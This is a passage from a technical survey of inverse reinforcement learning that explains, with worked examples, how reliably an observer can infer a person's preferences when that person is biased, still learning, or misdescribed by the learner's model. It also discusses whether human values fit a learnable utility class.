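The observer is assumed to know each patient's probability. If the doctor treats a patient at 12 per cent and sends home one at 8 per cent, $c$ must lie between 0.08 and 0.12. More patients near the threshold narrow this range. Let $p$ be the density of patients there, meaning that at least a fraction $p\varepsilon$ of them fall within $\varepsilon$ above $c$, and as many within $\varepsilon$ below it. Then

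$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This many decisions will probably include a patient from each of the two bands, and those two patients fix $c$ to the required accuracy.

If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then $p = 1$, and about 370 decisions give $c$ to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. If 95 per cent of cases are obvious and the rest are spread evenly, the same accuracy takes about 7,400. If every case is obvious, no number of decisions is enough, because doctors with very different values of $c$ all treat the same patients. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor.

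So uncertainty makes the doctor's preferences easier to learn. Cleo's observer had to arrange gambles to learn how much she liked the café, but a doctor faces a new gamble with every patient whose condition is uncertain. Juries face gambles too. When they convict on circumstantial evidence, they reveal something about how they weigh jailing an innocent person against freeing a guilty one. They reveal almost nothing about this when the evidence is irrefutable.

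### Doctors who ignore some of the evidence

The method also works for doctors who don't make the best possible decisions. Suppose a busy doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them. An observer who knows this can recalculate every patient's probability from those two measurements alone and look for the threshold as before. The bound stays the same, with $p$ now measured on the recalculated probabilities.

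If the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses, the number of decisions that is enough rises to about

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{p},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of all the decision rules the doctor might be using, taken together. For an accuracy of 0.01, the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000, where the earlier bound had $1/\varepsilon = 100$. Laidlaw and Russell show that some cases really do require a number of decisions proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but they leave open whether the number has to grow in proportion to $d$ or only to its square root.

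The number $\alpha$ comes from an extra condition, which is roughly that a small change in the doctor's threshold must not make the doctor much easier or harder to confuse with a doctor who uses different evidence. Without a condition like this, a doctor who ignores the ECG might make exactly the same decisions as one who reads it but weighs the two mistakes differently.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that assuming only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible isn't enough to identify $c$. Suppose a doctor treats everyone above 40 per cent, and very few patients fall between 40 and 60 per cent. The doctor may have $c = 0.4$ and make no mistakes, or may have $c = 0.6$ and treat a few patients unnecessarily, which adds very little to the average loss. Observing more patients won't show which is true. To tell the two apart, the observer needs to know where the doctor's mistakes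 come from.

The observer also has to assume that the doctor judges probabilities correctly. Laidlaw and Russell suggest using the method to test whether a doctor treats insured and uninsured patients alike. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent for insured patients and 20 per cent for uninsured ones. The doctor may care less about missing a heart attack in someone without insurance, or may care equally about both groups but think uninsured patients' risk is half what it really is. Both would lead to the same decisions, but they would call for different corrections.

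### Watching someone who is still learning

People often make mistakes because they don't yet know what they like. Suppose Nadia watches a film every evening and is still finding out whether she prefers thrillers, comedies or documentaries. Her regret is the enjoyment she has missed so far by not always watching her favourite kind. One weak assumption is that her average regret per evening tends to zero.

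Under this assumption, an observer can learn Nadia's favourite by guessing whatever she watched the evening before. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, shows that each guess loses exactly as much enjoyment as her own choice did a day earlier. If enjoyment ranges from 0 to 1 and her total regret over $T$ evenings is at most $f(T)$, the guesses lose at most $1 + f(T)$ in total, where the 1 covers the first evening. In a sequential task, the observer repeats the action she last took in the same state, and the 1 becomes the number of states.

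The observer can't learn how much Nadia likes the other kinds, and one example is enough to prove it. Suppose she watches a thriller every evening. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 to her and the other two kinds are worth 0, and she also has none if all three are worth the same. Her choices are identical in both cases, so any estimate must be far from the truth in at least one of them, and the total error grows in proportion to the number of evenings.

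The observer can learn more if Nadia is Boltzmann-rational with respect to her own estimates of the rewards, and those estimates converge to the true rewards. She then keeps choosing every kind of film with some probability. The observer counts how often she has chosen each one and reverses the Boltzmann formula:

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln p(a) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a'} \ln p(a')\right),$$

where $p(a)$ is the fraction of evenings on which she chose $a$, and $k$ is the number of options. If she has watched thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, and $\beta = 1$, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Subtracting the average makes the rewards add up to zero, which fixes the level that her choices leave open.

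The proof splits the observer's error into two parts. Nadia's past choices are a random sample, so their frequencies differ somewhat from the probabilities with which she made them. Those probabilities also differ from the ones she will settle on, because she was still learning. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error after $n$ evenings is at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2kT/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{f(n)}{n}\right),$$

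where $f(n)$ now limits the total error in Nadia's own estimates over those evenings, and $\kappa$ is the probability of the rarest option, either as observed so far or as it will eventually be, whichever is smaller. Both terms in the bracket shrink as her early evenings become a smaller part of the record. But if she watches documentaries once in a thousand evenings instead of once in ten, the bound is 100 times larger. It says nothing at all until she has tried everything once.

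In sequential tasks, the same method recovers the value of each action relative to the others in the same state. That leaves one number per state unknown, as it did for Ann and Ben.

The two assumptions about Nadia mostly exclude each other. If $\beta$ stays fixed and she likes some films more than others, she never stops choosing the worse ones, so her average regret never vanishes. The observer learns her full preferences because she keeps making these mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this kind of learner isn't a realistic model of people with limited reasoning ability, since she has to end up with perfect estimates of the rewards.

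They conjecture a better guarantee for Boltzmann-rational learners. It would measure error by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the behaviour implied by the learned rewards differs from the behaviour implied by the true ones. For a repeated choice like Nadia's, the conjectured total error over $T$ evenings is at most proportional to $\beta\sqrt{kT}$. For sequential tasks, the conjectured bound is $\beta\sqrt{T}$ times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Neither bound contains $1/\kappa$, so rare choices would no longer weaken the guarantee. They also list as an open question whether the observer can reliably pick a Boltzmann-rational learner's best option. For repeated choices, a guarantee of this kind with the factor $1/\kappa$ already follows from the bound above, because choosing by the learned rewards loses at most twice the largest error in them.

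*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) covers a case between the two assumptions, in which people repeatedly choose among options with unknown average payoffs. If they use one of a natural class of low-regret learning methods, the observer recovers the exact rewards in the limit, because they keep testing the worse options for long enough. With two options, the observer's smallest achievable error is inversely proportional to the square root of the learner's regret, so four times the regret halves that error.

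Other work assumes much more about how the person learns. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the parameters of each successive policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the observer needs to see only the actions, but must know the learning rate, and the learner must use a particular algorithm. These assumptions are reasonable for a computer program, but an observer would not know the learning rate of a person such as Nadia.

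### Several people who all fall short

Another option is to combine demonstrations from people who are bad at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that several demonstrators have the same reward function and that the observer knows an upper limit on how much each one loses compared with the best possible policy. A reward function stays feasible only if every demonstrator's loss under it is within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can therefore shrink the set of feasible reward functions but never enlarge it.

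This doesn't contradict the result about nearly optimal doctors, because Kim and colleagues have a more modest goal than finding a single reward function. They ask how much the truly best policy could lose under any reward function that is still feasible, and call this the gap. The gap is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy and has low limits.

The gap can be small even if every demonstrator is poor. Suppose a courier's limit is 0.10, and she loses 0.09 under some reward function that makes the best policy optimal. Suppose also that the best policy itself loses 0.02 under a wrong reward function. If the courier falls more than 0.09 behind the best policy under this wrong function, she loses more than 0.11 in total, so the observer can rule the function out. The gap is small if there is a demonstrator like this for every seriously wrong reward function.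 Her limit has to be nearly exact, though. If the observer had set it at 0.20 to be safe, a loss of just over 0.11 would not have ruled out the wrong function.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. Each demonstrator knew how to use some portals and ignored the rest. The comparison method, maximum entropy IRL, fits a Boltzmann-style model to all the demonstrations together. The table shows how much the truly best policy loses under the learned reward, so lower is better.

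| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible rewards | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible rewards | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew only one portal, adding demonstrators hardly improved maximum entropy IRL. The method tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and at any given portal 19 of the 20 did the wrong thing.

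The same pattern appeared with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. With the feasible-reward method, the learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

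A constant reward function is still always feasible. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the feasible reward function that most favours the demonstrators' behaviour over a baseline that the observer already knows is worse. When the limits are unknown, they suggest tuning them by trial and error.

The limits are hard to set for a person like Maria, because we can't say how much she loses by smoking unless we already know a good deal about what she wants. Even a correct limit could rule out only one of the three bad explanations, the one in which she always does what she least wants. The other two, that she wants nothing and that she wants whatever she does, would remain because she loses nothing under either.

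### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows the bias. They used simulated people because nobody can check a learned reward function against a real person's. Researchers would first have to infer the real person's rewards, which requires an assumption about that person's errors.

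Each simulated person planned ahead using the standard formula with one part changed. Some were Boltzmann-rational, too optimistic, or mistaken about how much control they had. Others were short-sighted, discounted the future hyperbolically, felt losses more strongly than gains, or cared mainly about the best moment of an experience. Each person acted in 20 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 2 actions. The observer knew the type and strength of the bias and calculated the exact probability of each of 64 possible reward functions.

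After 30 observed steps, the observer had learned more from a biased person than from a rational one at some strength of every type of bias except the one about gains and losses. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made learning harder.

One of their examples shows how a bias can help an observer infer what a person values. In a small grid, a large reward of 4 lies some way off and a smaller one lies nearby. A rational person takes the detour to the large reward whether the small one is worth 0 or 1, so the observer can't tell which it is. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the small reward if it is worth 1, so the observer can tell.

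The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible preferences, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, and the observer typically gave the true preference a probability of 25 per cent, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the probability rose to 50 per cent.

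Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about which of the candidate rewards is true, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely. As with choices between two options, the extra information comes from how often the person makes mistakes.

All these benefits disappear if the observer assumes the wrong bias. When the observer treated every simulated person as Boltzmann-rational, the loss in accuracy was much larger than the differences in accuracy between biases. The observer could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, the short-sighted person may walk to the small reward because they didn't look far enough ahead to consider the large one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality would conclude that the small reward can't be worth much less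 than the large one.

However, the observer doesn't always need an exact model. In many of the simulations, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness (planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting the future too heavily) did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

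## What happens when the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of a person is exactly right. Guarantees that assume a known pattern of errors are therefore useful in practice only if a small error in the model leads to a small error in what the observer infers. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a roughly correct model was often good enough. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the standard models of sequential behaviour have no general guarantee of this kind. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves such a guarantee under stronger assumptions.

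### Measuring the error

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The learner assumes a model $f$, but the person follows a different one, $g$. If the person's true reward function is $R^*$, the learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward function $R$ with $f(R) = g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is ε-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

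1. Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most ε.
2. Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most ε.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too.
4. $f$ and $g$ are not the same.

The first condition requires every reward function the learner might infer to be close to the true one. The second requires the same when the assumed model is correct, and the third ensures that some reward function always fits the observed behaviour.

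We also need a distance between reward functions, and simply comparing the numbers doesn't work. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the person's preferences as they were, while changing 0.01 to −0.01 can reverse them. Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so the first step is to find the smallest reward function (by sum of squares) that those two changes can produce. The next is to rescale it so that its squares add up to 1. If $s(R)$ is the result, the distance is

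$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert.$$

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that makes all policies equally good is at distance 0.5 from any that does not.

For a repeated choice like Nadia's, the first step just subtracts the average. Suppose thrillers are worth 3 to her, comedies 2 and documentaries 1. A learner that reverses these values is at distance 1 from the truth, and one that swaps only the values of thrillers and comedies is at distance 0.5. Skalse and Abate say that nearly unrelated reward functions are also about 0.5 apart, but their formula gives about 0.71. For example, values of 3, 0 and 3 are uncorrelated with Nadia's and are about 0.71 from hers.

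The distance matters because it limits the harm a system can do by acting on the learned rewards. The most a person can lose, as a share of the gap between their best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance.

### An error that does no harm

The rewards and the reliability β affect a Boltzmann-rational person's choices only through their product. If the learner assumes that β is 2 when it is really 1, the rewards it infers are half the true size. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change how they rank policies, so the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is 0 however wrong the assumed β is.

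Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong value of β, which represents how reliably the person picks the better option, is the only error under which the Boltzmann model is sure to recover the exact ranking of policies. This holds only if the person's β is the same in every situation. If someone chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home, a learner that assumes a single β will conclude that they care less about what happens at home.

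A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no such leeway, because optimal behaviour doesn't determine the full ranking of policies even when the assumption is true. The model therefore fails the second condition for small ε.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Suppose Leila walks home from work either directly or by way of a café. Stopping at the café is worth 1 to her, and nothing else about the walk matters to her. Her discount factor is 0.95, but the learner assumes it is 0.9.

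At 0.9, potential shaping makes no difference to behaviour, so the learner can't rule out that the true rewards include an extra $0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for every step from $s$ to $s'$. We can rewrite this term as

$$0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.95\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] - 0.05\,\Phi(s').$$

At Leila's real discount factor, the part in brackets is harmless, but the last part is not. If the café has a potential of 1,000 and the other places have 0, the shaping adds 900 to the step into the café and subtracts 1,000 from the step out. At 0.9 these cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. At 0.95 they add up to −50, so a reward function that makes the stop worth −49 fits Leila's behaviour as well as the true one does. If the café's potential were −1,000 instead, the stop would be worth 51.

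If the learner's discount factor were wrong by 0.0001, a potential of 500,000 would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee below 0.5. The result covers optimal behaviour, Boltzmann-rationality and the model with a bonus for unpredictable choices, in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

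The figure of 0.5 comes from pairs of reward functions that are almost opposite but lead to the same behaviour. Any reward function the learner infers must be at least about 0.5 away from one member of each pair. A learner could get a guarantee of 0.5 without looking at the data, by always inferring that the person is indifferent to everything.

Researchers are unlikely to avoid the problem by measuring discount factors better, since published estimates for people vary widely. Many people also seem to discount hyperbolically, so a model that assumes exponential discounting would be wrong about them in a different way. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for that error.

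### A slightly wrong picture of the environment

The learner also has to know where the person's actions lead. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid whose opposite edges are joined. On a dry floor, every step goes in the intended direction. On a slippery floor, a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and steps in other directions slip in the same way.

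Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for any movement to the right. Another gets 2 for a diagonal movement to the right but −1 for a straight one. Movements to the left have the opposite values for both. On the slippery floor, trying to go right is worth 1 on average to each of them, so they behave identically. On a dry floor, the first would go right and the second left. A learner that observes them on the slippery floor but models it as dry will draw the same conclusion about both, and must be badly wrong about at least one.

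The general theorem is as severe as the one for discounting. If S′-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, any error in the assumed transition probabilities rules out a guarantee below 0.5, even if the error affects only one action in one state. People act on their beliefs about the environment, so even perfect knowledge of the environment is not enough to model their behaviour correctly. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that people overestimate their control over random events and underestimate the effects of inertia.

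### Slightly wrong data

Suppose the learner's model is nearly right, so that the person's policy is always close to the one it predicts. Skalse and Abate show that the inferred rewards are then sure to be close to the truth only if very different reward functions always lead to clearly different policies. Much the same is true when a learner estimates the policy from a finite sample.

No continuous model has this property. A model is continuous if a small change in the rewards produces only a small change in the policy, as in Boltzmann-rationality. With β = 1, someone who values A at 0.01 and B at 0 picks A 50.25 per cent of the time. If the values were reversed, they would pick A 49.75 per cent of the time. The two rankings are opposite, so an error of half a percentage point can take the learner from one extreme of the STARC scale to the other.

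Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because values of 1.01 and 1 lead to the same choices as 0.01 and 0. The problem also arises when people rarely make mistakes. If three options are worth 20, 10 and 0, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the best one more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Swapping the values of the other two changes their frequencies by less than 0.005 percentage points, but moves the reward function by 0.5.

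For any one person with definite preferences, the estimates still converge to the truth as the data grow. But no fixed level of accuracy is enough for everyone, which was also the difficulty with the buyer whose purchases changed from one narrow stripe of budgets to the next. For Boltzmann-rational people, we can recover a guarantee if we exclude both those who are nearly indifferent and those who are nearly flawless.

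### One reward function that avoids the problem

In the environment where it watched Leila, the learner can avoid the effects of errors in the discount factor and the transition probabilities. It does this with a variant of Cao and colleagues' $\lambda \ln \pi$, in which each action's reward is the logarithm of its frequency relative to her most common action in the same situation. Leila stops at the café 73 per cent of the time, so walking straight home has a reward of ln(27/73), or about −1.

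If Leila is Boltzmann-rational and knows her environment, these rewards differ from her real ones only by scaling, and by potential shaping and S′-redistribution at her own discount factor. They therefore rank every policy correctly, and the learner can calculate them without knowing the discount factor or the transition probabilities. The learner still isn't robust under Skalse and Abate's definition, because the second condition also requires it to rank policies correctly at a discount factor of 0.95 when the person's own is 0.9.

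These rewards do little more than describe Leila's habits. If the café closed for good, they would still give the detour a higher value than the direct route. To predict that she would then walk straight home, the learner does need the right discount factor and transition probabilities.

### When a small error stays small

Hong and colleagues also begin with a bad case, in tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model the learner might assume and any finite set of observations, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the learner's squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. This person overvalues tiny intervals around exactly the actions that the learner observed. Hong and colleagues consider this too contrived to be likely in practice.

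Their positive result is a bound on the average error. Let θ* be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the ones that best fit the data under the learner's model, π* the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the policy that the model predicts for θ*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

The right-hand side averages the KL divergence between the two policies over the states the person visits. Halving that divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

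The bound requires a single best-fitting set of parameters. The policies must also be strongly log-concave in the parameters, and $c$ measures how strongly. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation task that breaks this rule, where going up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

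They also bound the KL divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the bound is 100. This is useless, because even a model that gives all five actions equal probability has a divergence of at most 1.6. If the discount factors differ by 0.0001, the bound falls to about 0.1. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows no such improvement as the discount factors get closer.

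The two results don't contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity that causes the problem in Leila's case. A learner that knows every reward except the value of the café can't add 900 to one step and subtract 1,000 from another. Hong and colleagues call the assumption of a unique best fit "rather strong" but treat ambiguity as a separate issue from errors in the model. Skalse and Abate's theorems suggest that we can't separate the two, because ambiguity lets a tiny error in the discount factor become a large error in the ranking.

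Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best fit. They also point out that reward functions with similar numbers can rank policies in opposite orders, so a small error in the parameters may do harm. Finally, they call log-concavity opaque and say Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined.

### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested their bound in three grids of 8 by 4 squares. A simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner knew everything except the goal's value, which it chose from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, and others discounted the future too heavily. As these biases grew, the error in the inferred value rose less than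 in proportion to the divergence between the person's policy and the model.

The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations of simulated players who either misjudged the engines or had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing a simplified version and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the learner's model from near-optimal play to the imitated human policy, the inferred position became more accurate.

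This is encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number, so the inferred reward could not differ from the true one by potential shaping. The researchers also knew the right answer because they had told the players what to aim for. And they improved the model by mixing in increasing amounts of the policy that generated the data, whereas psychologists refining a model of human behaviour have no such policy to mix in.

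### Mistaking what the options were

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of someone who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

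Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids with lava. In each grid, the person demonstrated the best route they had considered. The table shows how much worse the robot did, on average, than it would have done if it had known which routes the person considered. Each row covers 24 trials.

| Who considered the best route | The robot's list of routes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot | Part of the person's list | 0.04 |
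| Person and robot | The person's list and more | −0.04 |
| Person and robot | Partly overlaps the person's list | −0.001 |
| Robot only | The person's list and more | 0.228 |
| Robot only | Partly overlaps the person's list | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is exactly zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely in either order.

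In the last row, the robot can learn the opposite of the person's preferences. Suppose the person considers only two long routes through lava and picks the slightly better one. If the robot's list of the person's options contains that route and several shorter, safer ones, but not the other bad route, the person seems to have picked the worst route on the list. The robot then infers that the person prefers long routes and lava.

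Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, which makes the last row less likely. However, the robot in the peanut example makes that assumption and fails because the shopper never saw the better packet. A long list is safer only if people usually notice their best option.

### A person who is slightly off in the same way everywhere

The method for choosing informative environments also has a guarantee for imperfect demonstrators. Villin and colleagues assume that the person acts on slightly wrong reward weights, the same ones in every environment. The bound on what a system loses by acting on the learned reward then has an extra term, proportional to the person's largest loss in any listed environment from acting on those weights. More demonstrations don't shrink this term, so the guarantee never becomes better than the person's own performance.

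A wrong estimate of the person's reliability is no longer harmless in this setting, because the system also gets a bonus for unpredictable choices. Rewards of the wrong size therefore make it act too randomly or not randomly enough. Halving the relative error in the assumed reliability divides the bound on the resulting loss by four.

The guarantee covers only very small errors. In the combinations that the listed environments can reveal, the wrong weights must differ from the true ones by less than a limit that shrinks with the square of the number of steps. With the settings from Villin and colleagues' experiments, which had 100 steps, the limit is about 0.000005 for weights of length up to 1. The proof may be stricter than necessary. The guarantee also leaves out people like Leila, because someone with an unexpected discount factor generally seems to have different rewards in each environment.

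### Worst cases and typical people

A single pair of reward functions is enough to show that a model isn't robust, even if the learner would do well with almost everyone. Skalse and Abate explain how to adapt their definition to cover likely cases. Suppose 95 per cent of people have reward functions in some set, and the learner picks from that set whenever a function in it fits the observed behaviour. If the model is ε-robust within the set, the learner's error is at most ε for at least 95 per cent of people.

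Knowing that people's rewards are ordinary isn't enough to rule out large errors. In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate show that the results about discounting and transition probabilities hold for any true reward function. Each one has an alternative that fits the same behaviour but ranks policies very differently in the changed setting. Leila's rewards are ordinary, and only the alternative with 900 and −1,000 looks strange. The typical error therefore depends on whether the learner would ever choose such an alternative, which the theorems don't cover.

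The result about slightly wrong data is different, since its simplest examples involve people who seem almost indifferent. A mistake about them could still matter, because someone who picks A 50.25 per cent of the time may care a great deal about the choice and be very bad at making it.

Good results in typical cases also don't show how much harm rare cases do. In the worst row of Freedman and colleagues' table, the median loss was zero, but one of the 24 trials had a loss of 24.7, half the row's total loss.

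## The assumption that human values belong to a learnable class

Most of the guarantees so far assume realizability, meaning that the person's true utility function is one of the candidates the learner considers. This was true by construction for the imaginary buyers and travellers in the examples. For real people and everything they value, it amounts to four claims: people have a utility function, it stays the same while the learner observes them, it lies in the class the learner considers, and that class is small enough to learn.

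Researchers can't easily test these claims without defining values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

### Values without a common scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a utility function is at best an approximate representation of a person's preferences, partly because those preferences can have gaps. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option and yet not consider the two equally good.

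A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. Let A be staying, B be moving, and A+ be staying with slightly better pay. If A and B were equally good, the extra pay would make A+ better than B, but someone torn between freedom and security would probably still be torn. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give both A and A+ the same number as B while giving A+ a higher number than A.

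A learner that assumes a utility function will rank even options that the person does not rank. Suppose the person has to choose, and picks A over B half the time, A+ over B half the time, and A+ over A every time. If the three questions are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks B between A and A+. It predicts that the person will pick A+ over B 68 per cent of the time, and B over A just as often.

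Some evidence suggests that such gaps are common. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference can't explain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, bases a stronger objection on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights for these values to learn. One reply is to score each option separately on each value, and to leave two options unranked when each scores higher on a different value. Spizzirri considers this an improvement but points out that a system must still pick one option. To do so, it needs weights, an arbitrary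 rule or a person to ask every time.

But people deciding whether to emigrate face the same difficulty, and they do decide. Berlin's view implies that some choices have no right answer, but it doesn't prevent a learner from finding the answers that exist. If a person's definite preferences among finitely many options are consistent, we can extend them to a complete ranking. Some utility function therefore matches all of those preferences and adds new ones only between options the person hadn't ranked.

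This is the best defence of utility as an approximation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of it. They think people are often willing to trade off their values within a particular task, where a utility function can work well. They also value its compactness, since a list of comparisons would be enormous and would give little guidance about new options. But they worry about the preferences that the function adds. A system that relied on these might, for example, steer people towards certain careers before they had formed any preference between careers.

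Reward functions that add up rewards for separate steps also can't express the wish to keep a promise unless each state records that the person made one. A utility function over whole histories can express it, but if any such function is allowed, the greedy explanation, under which people want whatever they do, will always fit too. A class that includes an accurate description of people's values may therefore be too broad to learn.

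### Preferences that change

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable moral preferences are by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session. Depending on the scenario, people departed from their own usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult.

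A fixed utility function with Boltzmann-style errors would explain much of this, because it predicts frequent switching between nearly equal options. It wouldn't explain why models fitted to two of a person's sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. The correlation between agreement and time apart was weak (−0.12), but some people seem to have changed a lot. For those with the least stable answers and models, neural networks trained on one session usually became less accurate as time passed.

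Many participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, but their choices don't show why. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. A learner should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but both can produce the same choices.

Learning theory can handle slow change, at a price. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, study a learner whose target can change after every answer, so that the old and new targets disagree on at most a fraction Δ of questions. If the learner uses only the last $m$ answers, the oldest is out of date on up to a fraction $m\Delta$ of questions. Using fewer answers avoids this but leaves more to chance, which adds an error of about $d/m$ for a class of VC dimension $d$. The sum of the two is smallest when

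$$m = \sqrt{d/\Delta}, \qquad \text{which gives an error of about } 2\sqrt{d\Delta}.$$

With $d = 10$ and Δ = 0.0001, the learner should use about the last 316 answers, and its error is about 6 per cent, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Waiting for more answers doesn't help, because the old ones go out of date. Asking four times as often halves the error, because the person changes less between questions. For some classes, including linear rules, no method can avoid an error proportional to $\sqrt{d\Delta}$.

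If the distribution that generates the questions and answers can also drift, the bound becomes proportional to $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$, and *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) reports that no better bound is possible. With the same numbers, $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$ is 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for $\sqrt{d\Delta}$.

### Preferences that the learner influences

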